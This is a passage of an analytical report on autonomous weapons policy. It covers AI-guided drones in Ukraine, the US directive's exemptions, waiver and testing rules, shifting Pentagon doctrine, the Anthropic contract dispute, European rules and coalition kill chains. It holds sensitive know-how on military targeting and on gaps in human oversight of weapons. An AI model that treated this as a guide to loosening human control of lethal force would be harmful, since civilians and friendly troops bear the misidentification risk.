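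Russia had been working towards such attacks for some time. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes an earlier model, the V2U, that also uses an Nvidia computer to fly and select targets. Tom's Hardware dates the V2U's combat use to February 2025 and the first AI-guided Molniya flights to May 2026. Zaporizhzhia has responded with about 240 miles of netting and plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets may make a drone miss the tanks, but nobody can be sure what it will hit instead.

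### Which pressures require a machine to decide

Ukraine has urgent reasons to rely on machines. The Cipher Brief reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has hunted Ukrainian crews well behind the front since 2024, and that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and Fedorov disclosed on taking office that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave.

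These facts strongly support moving people out of danger, but that doesn't require removing them from the decision. An operator who flies a drone from a cellar in Kyiv is safer than one in a trench and can still refuse a strike. Fedorov aimed first to let operators work from anywhere in the country, and eventually to reach full autonomy. Mykhailo Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, made a similar demand of his engineers on 30 November. UA.News' *Drapatiy Introduced the New Commander of the Ukrainian Armed Forces Support Forces* reports that he wants machines to lay mines and clear obstacles while a sapper controls the work from a safe place.

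The shortage of pilots is a stronger reason to hand more decisions to machines than the danger pilots face. Drones are cheap, and Brovdi puts the average cost of killing or wounding a Russian soldier at $1,050 over the autumn and $859 in November. But trained pilots are scarce, so a commander has reason to want each of them to handle more drones. Dmytro Sofyna, head of the Ukrainian AI company Winstars.AI, told РБК-Україна that operators are gradually moving from flying one drone by hand to giving a task to a whole group, in which algorithms can share out roles and routes. If ten drones in a group find targets within the same minute, their operator has six seconds for each. She could have them circle and wait, but circling drones are easier to shoot down.

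Jamming differs from all of these because adding pilots cannot restore a broken link. A commander can then use terminal guidance on a target someone has already picked, let the drone search within limits set before launch, or not attack. Fibre-optic cables and better radios can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The argument for autonomous selection is therefore strongest where a target is beyond the reach of any reliable link and will have moved before a crew can find it. It is much weaker near the front, where a pilot can often lock on before losing contact.

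### Misidentification and friendly fire

Even at the front, the software identifies targets crudely. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that it compares a camera's picture with stored examples and steers towards the match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. International Business Times gives "military truck" and "person" as typical categories, neither of which distinguishes Russian from Ukrainian. Both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles, and their soldiers look much alike in muddy camouflage.

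A crew piloting a drone can tell Russian vehicles from Ukrainian ones using information such as a radio call from a neighbouring unit or the direction from which a vehicle came. An autonomous drone has to rely mostly on its position. UNIAN reports that Ukrainian drones near the front work mainly within 1.5 kilometres of the line of contact, so a navigation error of that size could lead a drone to search for Ukrainian trucks instead of Russian ones. One of UNN's experts worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself may suffer an error on the way and then threaten friendly troops or civilians.

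This gives Ukrainian commanders a practical reason for caution as well as a legal one. InternetUA notes that a Bakhmut-style attack needs careful planning because it risks hitting friendly troops. Every unit nearby would have to know the search area and stay out of it, and if one unit did not get the message, nobody could call the drones back. The British scholar Anthony King, quoted by Главком, thinks human control is both more effective and more ethical at this stage of the war.

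It is harder to know how much Ukrainian soldiers distrust the technology. Polozhukhno stresses that his forces take great care to avoid civilian casualties, but his ministry bans full autonomy, so he would be unlikely to tell a foreign magazine if he used it. The soldier who praised AI for spotting targets a kilometre away did not sound at all distrustful. Soldiers may reasonably trust the software to draw a square around a target but not to attack it.

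### The ministry's ban

No account of the ban quotes its text. UNITED24 Media reports both that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ban is an internal instruction. Participants at the embassy's press event described the ban as the government's current position, under which a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target. Small Wars Journal calls it a prohibition on using AI in the final stage of an interception, but that cannot be literally true because the ministry openly promotes drones that steer themselves into their targets.

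Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether the ban covers the disputed cases, which are tests, fixed targets and attacks on other drones. The trials in Crimea would have broken a rule that applied to every attack, but not one that allowed the ministry to authorise experiments. Publishing the rule would do Ukraine little harm, since it could state who must confirm what and still keep the technical details secret.

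A Ukrainian Cabinet resolution in March 2026 opened a ministry platform where manufacturers can train AI on labelled photographs and video from the front, without direct access to sensitive databases, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. Better training data should reduce misidentification. The resolution also serves a policy of increasing autonomy, and UNN's report mentions no limits on what the trained drones may do.

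The ban may be relaxed. Kokhanovskyy and others at the press event said that officials were discussing this with defence companies. Since then, Fedorov, the most prominent advocate of autonomy in government, has left the post of defence minister, which he held only from 14 January to 16 July 2026 (Interia, *Zmiany w ukraińskim rządzie. Rada Najwyższa zdecydowała, jest nowy minister*). Parliament appointed Yevhenii Khmara on 19 August. He is known for planning Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia (Peleschuk and Dysa, 2026, *Zelensky faces fresh turmoil as Ukraine appoints new defence minister*). Khmara told parliament that technology should keep the risk to Ukraine's defenders as low as possible, but this does not show whether he would let a drone confirm its own target.

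At the UN, Ukraine has supported resolutions that emphasise the human role in the use of force. LB.ua lists it among the states that favoured or would have accepted a new protocol on autonomous weapons at the review conference in November 2026. Testing a weapon does not necessarily contradict supporting limits on it. Because Ukraine faces Russian autonomous drones, it has good reason to want rules that also bind Russia and to fear rules that bind only Ukraine.

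### Whether a country under attack owes a justification

Brovdi, who has led the Unmanned Systems Forces since June 2025, told The Daily Telegraph in the autumn that combining AI with uncrewed weapons would produce something people would struggle to control. "Humanity is losing control, in my opinion, however subjective it may be," he said. He still held the post in early December 2026, after a presidential adviser dismissed reports of his replacement as fake, according to UA.News' *Zelenskyy's Office Denies Rumors of Madyar's Dismissal*.

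His warning deserves attention because it runs partly against the interests of his own branch, although he also urges allies to build drone forces faster. TechRadar points out that his forecasts have been wrong before. In September 2024 he expected Ukrainian drones to stop needing human pilots within six to eight months. More than two years later, his forces are still losing pilots. He may be right about the trend but expect it too soon, in which case governments have more time to act than his tone suggests.

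Some Ukrainians regard the debate as a luxury for countries at peace. Their case, as set out by UNITED24 Media, is strong: Ukraine did not choose this war, its enemy already uses drones that select targets, and more people may die with each month of hesitation. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told the outlet that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that this will always conflict with international law to some extent.

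That is probably correct as a prediction, but it fails as a justification because the same reasoning would excuse using poison gas as readily as an autonomous drone. The law of war also applies to both sides regardless of who attacked first, so Ukraine's commanders have the same duty to verify targets as Russia's. Most of the people at risk from Ukrainian commanders' mistakes are themselves Ukrainian, whether soldiers near the front or civilians in occupied towns. Someone who thinks Ukraine owes foreigners no explanation could still accept that it owes one to these soldiers and civilians.

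Hoskins also calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators face constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the machine. Even if an operator disagrees with the AI and turns out to be right, he argues, it ultimately changes nothing. The pressure is real, but an operator's disagreement can still change the outcome. An operator who sees a farmer in a truck that the software has marked as military can save the farmer's life by steering away.

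The appeal to survival is much more persuasive for some weapons than for others. When dozens of attack drones approach a city at night, the targets are machines, and waiting for a person to approve every intercept could kill the people the rule is meant to protect. For a quadcopter ordered to attack everything it recognises in a contested area, Ukraine would have to show that a piloted drone or one with terminal guidance could not have done the job. Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test does not indicate that anyone checked whether those alternatives would have worked.

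## National rules in the United States and its European allies

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is public, unlike Ukraine's ban. It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the current version came out, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy at the time.

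Most of the directive is about types of weapon. Senior officials decide whether the department may build and field a given type. A commander can later launch the weapon without approving the individual objects it hits.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A Patriot battery in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous under it, even though its crew can abort an interceptor in flight.

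Under the directive, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to select. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and guide the munition to the target. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision, so an operator who clicks on ten potential targets in ten seconds has selected all ten.

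Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. The category can therefore depend on the crew's tactics as well as the missile's design.

The Department of Defense directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion appears to cover advisory software such as the Maven Smart System.

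The law of war still binds an officer who acts on that software's recommendations. The software also falls under the department's five general ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, which require staff to exercise appropriate judgement and care and to understand the technology well enough for their role. But no senior official has to approve a detection threshold or a ranking rule before a command starts using it.

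CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Testers would then have to examine the software that finds and ranks targets as closely as they examine a missile. It is hard to decide which parts of the software would count as the weapon, since Maven also holds maps, documents and the positions of friendly troops. Developers also update Maven's models often, and requiring two senior reviews for every significant update could delay fixes and leave analysts using software with known faults. A lighter review, limited to the functions that nominate and rank targets, might avoid most of that delay.

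### Judgement and testing

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* interprets the phrase as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. On this reading, a commander can meet the standard before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

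The testing rules are more specific. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must show that they can reprogram its algorithms quickly. Its controls must clearly show a trained operator the weapon's status and which steps she and the weapon each perform, and give her a clear way to switch its functions on and off. After the first operational tests, the department keeps collecting data and tests later changes to the software.

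Suppose a launcher-hunting munition rarely mistakes anything else for a launcher in desert tests, and a command then wants to use it over farmland full of trucks that look like launchers. The directive requires the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes like this and to test again if the old results no longer give enough confidence. If the change is large enough, the munition also needs a new senior review.

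The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. That is reasonable, because a weapon could avoid every mistake by never firing. But the directive does not specify an acceptable level, and the public does not know what error rate the department has accepted for any weapon.

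### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish its attacks within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

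The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, two kinds of supervised defence, and non-lethal force against objects. The following cases assume that nobody has already approved the weapon.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one truck that an operator picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Munition that searches 20 km² for launchers | Yes | It selects the individual target |
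| Ship's gun firing automatically at incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No | It defends people on board against a fast or massed attack |
| The same gun set to fire automatically at people | Yes | The exemption covers only attacks on "materiel" |
| Supervised interceptors guarding a deployed uncrewed boat | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel against objects |
| Device that automatically disables vehicles without physical force | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |

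The exemptions for defence make sense when a delay of seconds could sink a ship, but the exempted weapons are still dangerous. "Materiel" normally includes aircraft, and the wording does not clearly exclude piloted ones. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down aircraft that their crews or software had mistaken for missiles.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not exempt weapons from the testing rules or the requirement that they allow human judgement, but in practice it removes the officials' check on whether developers have met those requirements. The clause sets no time limit and does not define urgency.

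The definitions also allow experiments. Formal development begins only after an early design review or a comparable milestone, and "fielding" excludes tests and exercises. Engineers can therefore fly a prototype on a test range and let it select its own targets before senior officials have reviewed it. Sending the same prototype into combat would presumably count as operational use, even if its makers called the mission a trial, as with the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut.

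According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive or which weapons have gone through review. The 2023 rewrite of the directive did not impose major new limits on developers. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 mainly by adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process.

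### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive governs weapons, while joint targeting doctrine sets out how staffs should choose and attack targets. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of the doctrine with a new chapter on the future. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text. According to its report, carried by NDTV, the text describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and predicts a move towards systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require American forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

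In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. How much this matters depends on what the software initiates. If it redirects a drone to take a second look at a truck, human monitoring is probably enough, and the second look may make the farmer safer. If it launches a missile, the officer has only the missile's flight time to notice a mistake. The passages Bloomberg quotes do not distinguish between these actions.

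The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine acknowledges that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

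When Bloomberg asked about the text, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the statement describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the statement is accurate about the present only if read narrowly, because American crews already use air defences that fire without a person approving each shot. The official may not have regarded those older systems as AI, or their shots as "critical operational decisions", but did not define either term.

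The doctrine matters because officers train and plan by it, and developers learn from it what their customers expect to want. A planner who assumes that AI will start attacks has less reason to budget for the analysts and lawyers who would otherwise check them. The doctrine's chapter about the future does not authorise anyone to field a weapon, however, and a new autonomous weapon would still have to comply with the directive.

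### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year. The directive must help the department adopt AI in a way that respects the chain of command. It must also be consistent with the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

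The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action, so a supervised weapon could meet the definition without anyone approving its individual targets. The memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to remove people from decisions, but it mentions human oversight of AI only once, in an accusation that America's competitors neglect it.

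In a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks. He worried about friendly fire and accidents that kill civilians in countries hosting American forces. Such accidents might lead those countries to withdraw the use of their bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He also asked how the new text would prevent harm from decision support software's targeting recommendations, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had its own staff to prevent civilian harm.

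The deadline was 3 September. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) reported that the government had still not published a new version in late September, and cited The Washington Post's report that the Pentagon was still revising it. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest known public version. The Pentagon may have revised it in secret, since it kept its new targeting doctrine private and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. But a directive that thousands of developers and officers must follow would be hard to apply in secret.

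The direction of the rewrite is also uncertain. At UN talks in September, American and Russian diplomats got a provision for human checks of AI-identified targets removed from a draft, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. This is only a hint, because a government may resist an international rule and still keep a similar one at home. In the new directive, changes to the exemptions and the waiver will probably matter more than whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" remains, since the Pentagon could keep the phrase and still exempt far more weapons from senior review.

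### A new command and a Senate bill

Hegseth announced on 30 September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command does not exist yet, but he set up a team called Project Agincourt to plan it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team's leaders issued a timetable on 30 November. They want to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027.

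It is unclear how much of this requires congressional action. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress, but that the Senate must confirm its commander and that its special budget and buying powers may require legislation. The November memo similarly states that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

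The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces. The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, does not cover who approves an attack. Project Agincourt will also try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and the Army wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. The directive's testing rules apply however the department buys a weapon, but faster buying puts pressure on the testers, because their objections would delay a weapon that a four-star commander is waiting for.

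Congress may put some of the existing rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than the directive's main policy, which requires that weapons allow people to exercise such judgement. A well-designed screen could satisfy the directive, but the bill would also require the Pentagon to ensure that the person using it was exercising judgement.

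The draft also gives some content to the phrase. Systems would have to:

- allow operators to supervise them, and give them adequate data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or stop, with a fail-safe return to manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

None of this requires approval of each target, and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The supervision rules could still cause problems for a munition that searches for targets after jamming has cut its link. Its makers might argue that the design allows supervision whenever a link exists, but a court or a sceptical senator might answer that nobody can supervise a weapon that is out of contact.

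The records would fill some of the gaps that investigators have faced at Minab and elsewhere. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that units could learn of a fault from one another before it killed someone. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A separate section would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational testing. Because a command eager to field a weapon is a poor judge of whether it is ready, Congress would need to settle which office has final authority over testing if both provisions became law.

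One absolute rule in the draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. AI could still help with nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

The draft would also put the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary could not rewrite it in 90 days. But it is only a committee text. In October the National Law Review noted that the section on the robotics command was only in the Senate's version and might not be in the final act.

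### Whether a supplier may set limits

The directive helps explain the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so that wording would have allowed a use that Anthropic's contract excluded. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

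Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company holds that people should make the final decision to use force. A developer often knows a model's weaknesses better than its customers do. It can also normally choose what it sells and on what terms, and customers who dislike the terms can buy elsewhere.

The Pentagon argues that the government, rather than its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. A company that makes missiles does not choose their targets, and voters cannot remove a software supplier as they can a president. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work on the day of an attack. If a supplier could withdraw its model because it disagreed with a mission, soldiers who had planned around that model might be in danger. This objection to supplier control applies even if a supplier's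 judgement is good, because the next supplier's might not be.

The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. Testers can examine whether a model is reliable enough for a particular weapon, and a failed test should persuade generals as well as engineers. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the confusion over what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive defines "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" weapons but not "fully autonomous" ones, and a supervised air defence system is autonomous under its definition. The two sides could therefore sign the same sentence and still disagree about whether it allowed Claude to run such a system.

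Even if they agreed on the facts and the words, someone would still have to decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' article that Congress should set the limits. That seems best for a rule meant to last, because a statute binds the Pentagon whichever model it buys, while a supplier's limit covers only that supplier's product, which the Pentagon can replace. Until Congress acts, such limits may exist only in contracts.

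The courts have not settled whether AI suppliers may restrict military use of their systems. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another statute while it heard the case. Both rulings were interim and concerned how the government may treat a critic, and neither gave suppliers a general right to restrict military use.

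Trump's June memorandum strengthens the government's position in future contracts. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

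The Council on Foreign Relations reads this as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use, though the text is less explicit. A contract clause forbidding a particular use is a promise by the customer and does not by itself let the supplier switch anything off. But if the supplier may cancel the service when the customer breaks that promise, it can prevent use, and the order seems to apply. A company could perhaps keep a written limit if it gave up the means to enforce it.

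### Britain

Britain, Germany and France are parties to Additional Protocol I, which obliges them to review the legality of new weapons. The United States is not a party and conducts such reviews under its own policies. None of the three European states has a detailed public counterpart to the American directive. They set out their positions in policy papers, coalition agreements and official opinions, which makes the positions harder to compare.

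The central British document is *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a Ministry of Defence policy of June 2022. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. A commander who sends a munition to search a fixed area for a fixed time could therefore comply without approving the individual target, much as she could under the American directive.

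In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in February 2024, repeating that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. That assurance is hard to test without a definition, because the government can say that any new weapon is not fully autonomous.

British rules on advisory software go further than the American directive. *Joint Service Publication 936*, issued by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, sets rules for AI throughout British defence, including programs that only rank targets. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess its ethical risks. The publication does not prescribe how long an officer must spend on a recommendation, but it requires someone to consider the danger of automation bias before the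 software enters service.

The British government is reportedly reviewing whether a human must always choose the target. If it decides that this is unnecessary, it may not have to change much of the 2022 policy, which already accepts control through preset limits. The bigger change would be that ministers could no longer truthfully tell the public that a person picks every target, though they could still say that people remain involved.

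### Germany and France

Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. The 2018 agreement took a similar position. The word "entirely" limits the scope of this rejection. Germany operates Patriot batteries, which can fire automatically under supervision, and does not regard them as forbidden. A munition that a commander launches into a limited area is not obviously beyond human control either.

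A coalition agreement is also a political commitment that courts cannot enforce, and a new government can abandon it. German law normally requires approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for armed missions abroad. The Bundestag decides whether soldiers go and under what mandate, but it does not choose targets.

France has the clearest definitions of the three. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond any human control. In April 2021 the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee published an opinion that divides lethal weapons into two classes.

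The committee believes France should renounce fully autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that can change their own rules of operation, especially for attacking targets, beyond the limits people have set, and that can act without the military command assessing the situation. The committee accepts partially autonomous weapons. A commander who has assessed the situation may assign them tasks such as identifying, classifying and attacking targets, within limits of time, space and other conditions.

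A commander might send the launcher-hunting munition over 2 square kilometres of farmland for ten minutes to strike the first match. Under the American definition, it would be an autonomous weapon, and officials would have to review it twice. The French committee would probably call it partially autonomous and permit it, provided the commander had assessed the area. A French promise to renounce "fully autonomous weapons" can therefore sound stricter than the American directive while leaving the commander just as free to use that munition.

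The French approach has the advantage of requiring the command to assess the situation and tying permission to the limits the command sets. Most of the protection for civilians in such an attack comes from this assessment and these limits. But the committee only advises the minister, and its opinion sets no maximum area or duration.

### Who must decide, and when

| Rule | Who must decide | When | Exceptions and gaps |
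|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Senior officials approve the type of weapon; commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" judgement over its use | Officials before development and again before fielding; commanders at the latest when they activate it | Four exempt categories, a waiver for urgent need, and no coverage of software that is not part of a weapon |
| US Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Personnel must exercise that judgement and be able to supervise and stop the weapon | Before and during use | Not law; no approval of each target; AI may never decide on a nuclear launch |
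| Britain, 2022 policy | People, to a degree that suits the context | During the attack, or earlier by setting limits | No working definition of an autonomous weapon; reportedly under review |
| Germany, 2021 coalition agreement | A human must keep some control over the weapon | Not specified | Rejects only weapons entirely beyond human control; not legally binding |
| France, 2021 ethics opinion | The military command assesses the situation and sets the limits | Before the weapon starts its task | The weapon may select and attack within those limits; the opinion is advisory |

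## Why the allies have no common rule

A joint strike can fall under several national rules at once. Suppose three allies are hunting rocket launchers together. The first ally's drone films a covered truck, the second ally's software labels it a launcher, and the third ally has a munition close enough to hit it. The first ally requires a person to authorise every attack. The second lets a weapon attack by itself inside an area that a commander has approved. The third treats the attack as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation.

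In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asks which of three such rules governs when allies share a kill chain. If the truck turns out to be a farmer's, the blame could plausibly fall on the state that fired the munition, the state whose drone pointed to the truck, or the commander who configured the network, and nobody designates one of them in advance.

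### Caveats at human speed

Coalition members have long fought under different rules. A national caveat is a restriction that a state places on what its forces may do within a coalition, such as a ban on leaving one province. In allied air campaigns, countries have also posted officers to the command centre with a "red card", the power to refuse a mission for their own forces. Governments can also object at a higher level, as France did during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo when it refused to approve strikes on some of Belgrade's bridges.

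Caveats let planners find someone who is allowed to do the job, but they do not reconcile the allies' rules. In the case of the truck, the first ally's officer might watch the video for ten minutes and refuse to let anyone use the video for an attack. Everyone would know that the first ally's rule had stopped the strike, and the planners could then send another ally's drone, wait, or let the truck go.

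That works because the officer hears about the strike before it happens. If the network passes the drone's detection to the munition within two seconds, she may learn of the strike only when she sees the explosion. There are also more combinations to check. If eight countries each contribute sensors and weapons, there are 64 ways to pair one country's sensors with a country's weapons, and 56 of them involve two different countries.

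Oktenli argues that the coalition's commander cannot resolve such conflicts, because a fast network is meant to act before she can decide. That is true during an attack, but she can settle the question beforehand, for example by ordering that no munition may act on the first ally's video without that ally's consent. A Patriot crew similarly chooses a firing mode before any missile appears. If nobody gives such an order, the network's default settings determine whether the video is used, and a cautious ally could discover afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade. Oktenli calls this a foreseeable danger rather than a current crisis, and cites no strike in which it has happened.

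### If the strictest rule governed

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system, which would require governments to work out what their rules are. The system would apply the most restrictive threshold, so no state would contribute to an attack that its declared rule prohibited. It would also record which threshold it had applied, which would help investigators. The allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises.

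One drawback is that some members' strict rules would also bind others. Suppose 8 of NATO's 32 members require a person to approve every target, and planners pick the members in each kill chain at random. A chain that uses two members' forces has a 44 per cent chance of including a strict one. With three members the chance is 59 per cent, and with five it is 79 per cent. A rule held by a quarter of the alliance would therefore govern most attacks involving three or more members.

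That might be a good result when the target is a truck beside a village, but it could be disastrous when missiles are heading towards a barracks. States would therefore need to declare separate rules for different targets. This should be feasible, since even Germany accepts supervised automatic fire from its Patriot batteries.

A second problem is that a planner in a hurry could leave the strict ally's drone out of the chain to avoid that ally's rule. If only that drone's video showed children near the truck, the planner would miss evidence that could have saved them, because of a rule meant to protect civilians. A better version of the rule would let any ally's data be used to stop an attack, even if that ally did not allow its data to be used to start one.

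The strictest rule is also not always easy to identify. One ally might require a person to approve each target but allow attacks on soldiers, while another lets munitions search on their own but only for vehicles. The system could apply both restrictions, but with ten allies the combined rule might be narrower than any of them wanted. Software can also enforce a boundary or a time limit, but it cannot apply a government's view of when civilian harm becomes excessive, so the system would have to send that question to a person from one of the countries involved.

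The declarations would be sensitive too, because an enemy who learned which sectors required human approval might send its drones there first. Still, the drawbacks seem acceptable when planners have hours to prepare a strike on land. The proposal is weakest for defence against a sudden mass attack.

### What NATO has agreed

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in 2021. They are lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

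All three allies in the example could satisfy these principles by naming a responsible officer, testing their software and fitting an off switch, and still disagree about whether a person must approve the attack on the truck. Oktenli makes the same point, calling the principles serious but "not thresholds". He adds that NATO's expert bodies have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. The alliance also has a plan for introducing autonomous systems and holds regular exercises to make them work together, but it has made much less progress on deciding who may authorise what they do.

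Even this general agreement depended on American leadership, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank. European governments assumed that Washington would stay within the shared principles and that the American AI-enabled weapons they bought would too. ICDS argues that the second Trump administration has since abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy to compete with China. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement, although the latest public version of the directive still contains it.

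### The eastern flank

The allies' practice may be converging faster than their policies. The alliance is building a digital battlefield network, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, along its borders with Russia and Belarus, from northern Finland to the Black Sea. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, citing Politico, reports that AI would link thousands of drones, sensors and satellites to detect incursions and form a first line of defence. Tanks, aircraft and artillery would remain the main force.

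Western officials say they are not aiming for full autonomy. Software would help fly the drones, and people would decide which targets to hit. Major Ben Schiff, an American officer who manages the network's data system, points out that the alliance does not have a million pilots. He wants to automate the dullest part of the flight, when a drone circles in search of targets.

If a person really chooses each target, the plan would satisfy even the strictest of the three allies, but the alliance may then run short of approvers instead of pilots. Suppose 1,000 drones each find a possible target and a proper decision takes two minutes. If the detections arrive over an hour, 34 people could handle them. If they arrive within ten minutes, it would take 200. An alliance of this size could supply that many, but it would have to train them and keep them on duty.

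It also matters which country's people make the decision. The data system connects previously incompatible networks from several countries. American officers want it to replace the linear kill chain with a "kill web", in which data from many sensors can quickly reach many weapons and operators. This would create more pairings across borders, and the officers did not explain whose national rule would apply when one country's sensor finds a target for another country's drone. Their promise that people will choose applies to a planned system, and no ally has to adopt it as a rule for its other weapons.

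### The summit in A Coruña

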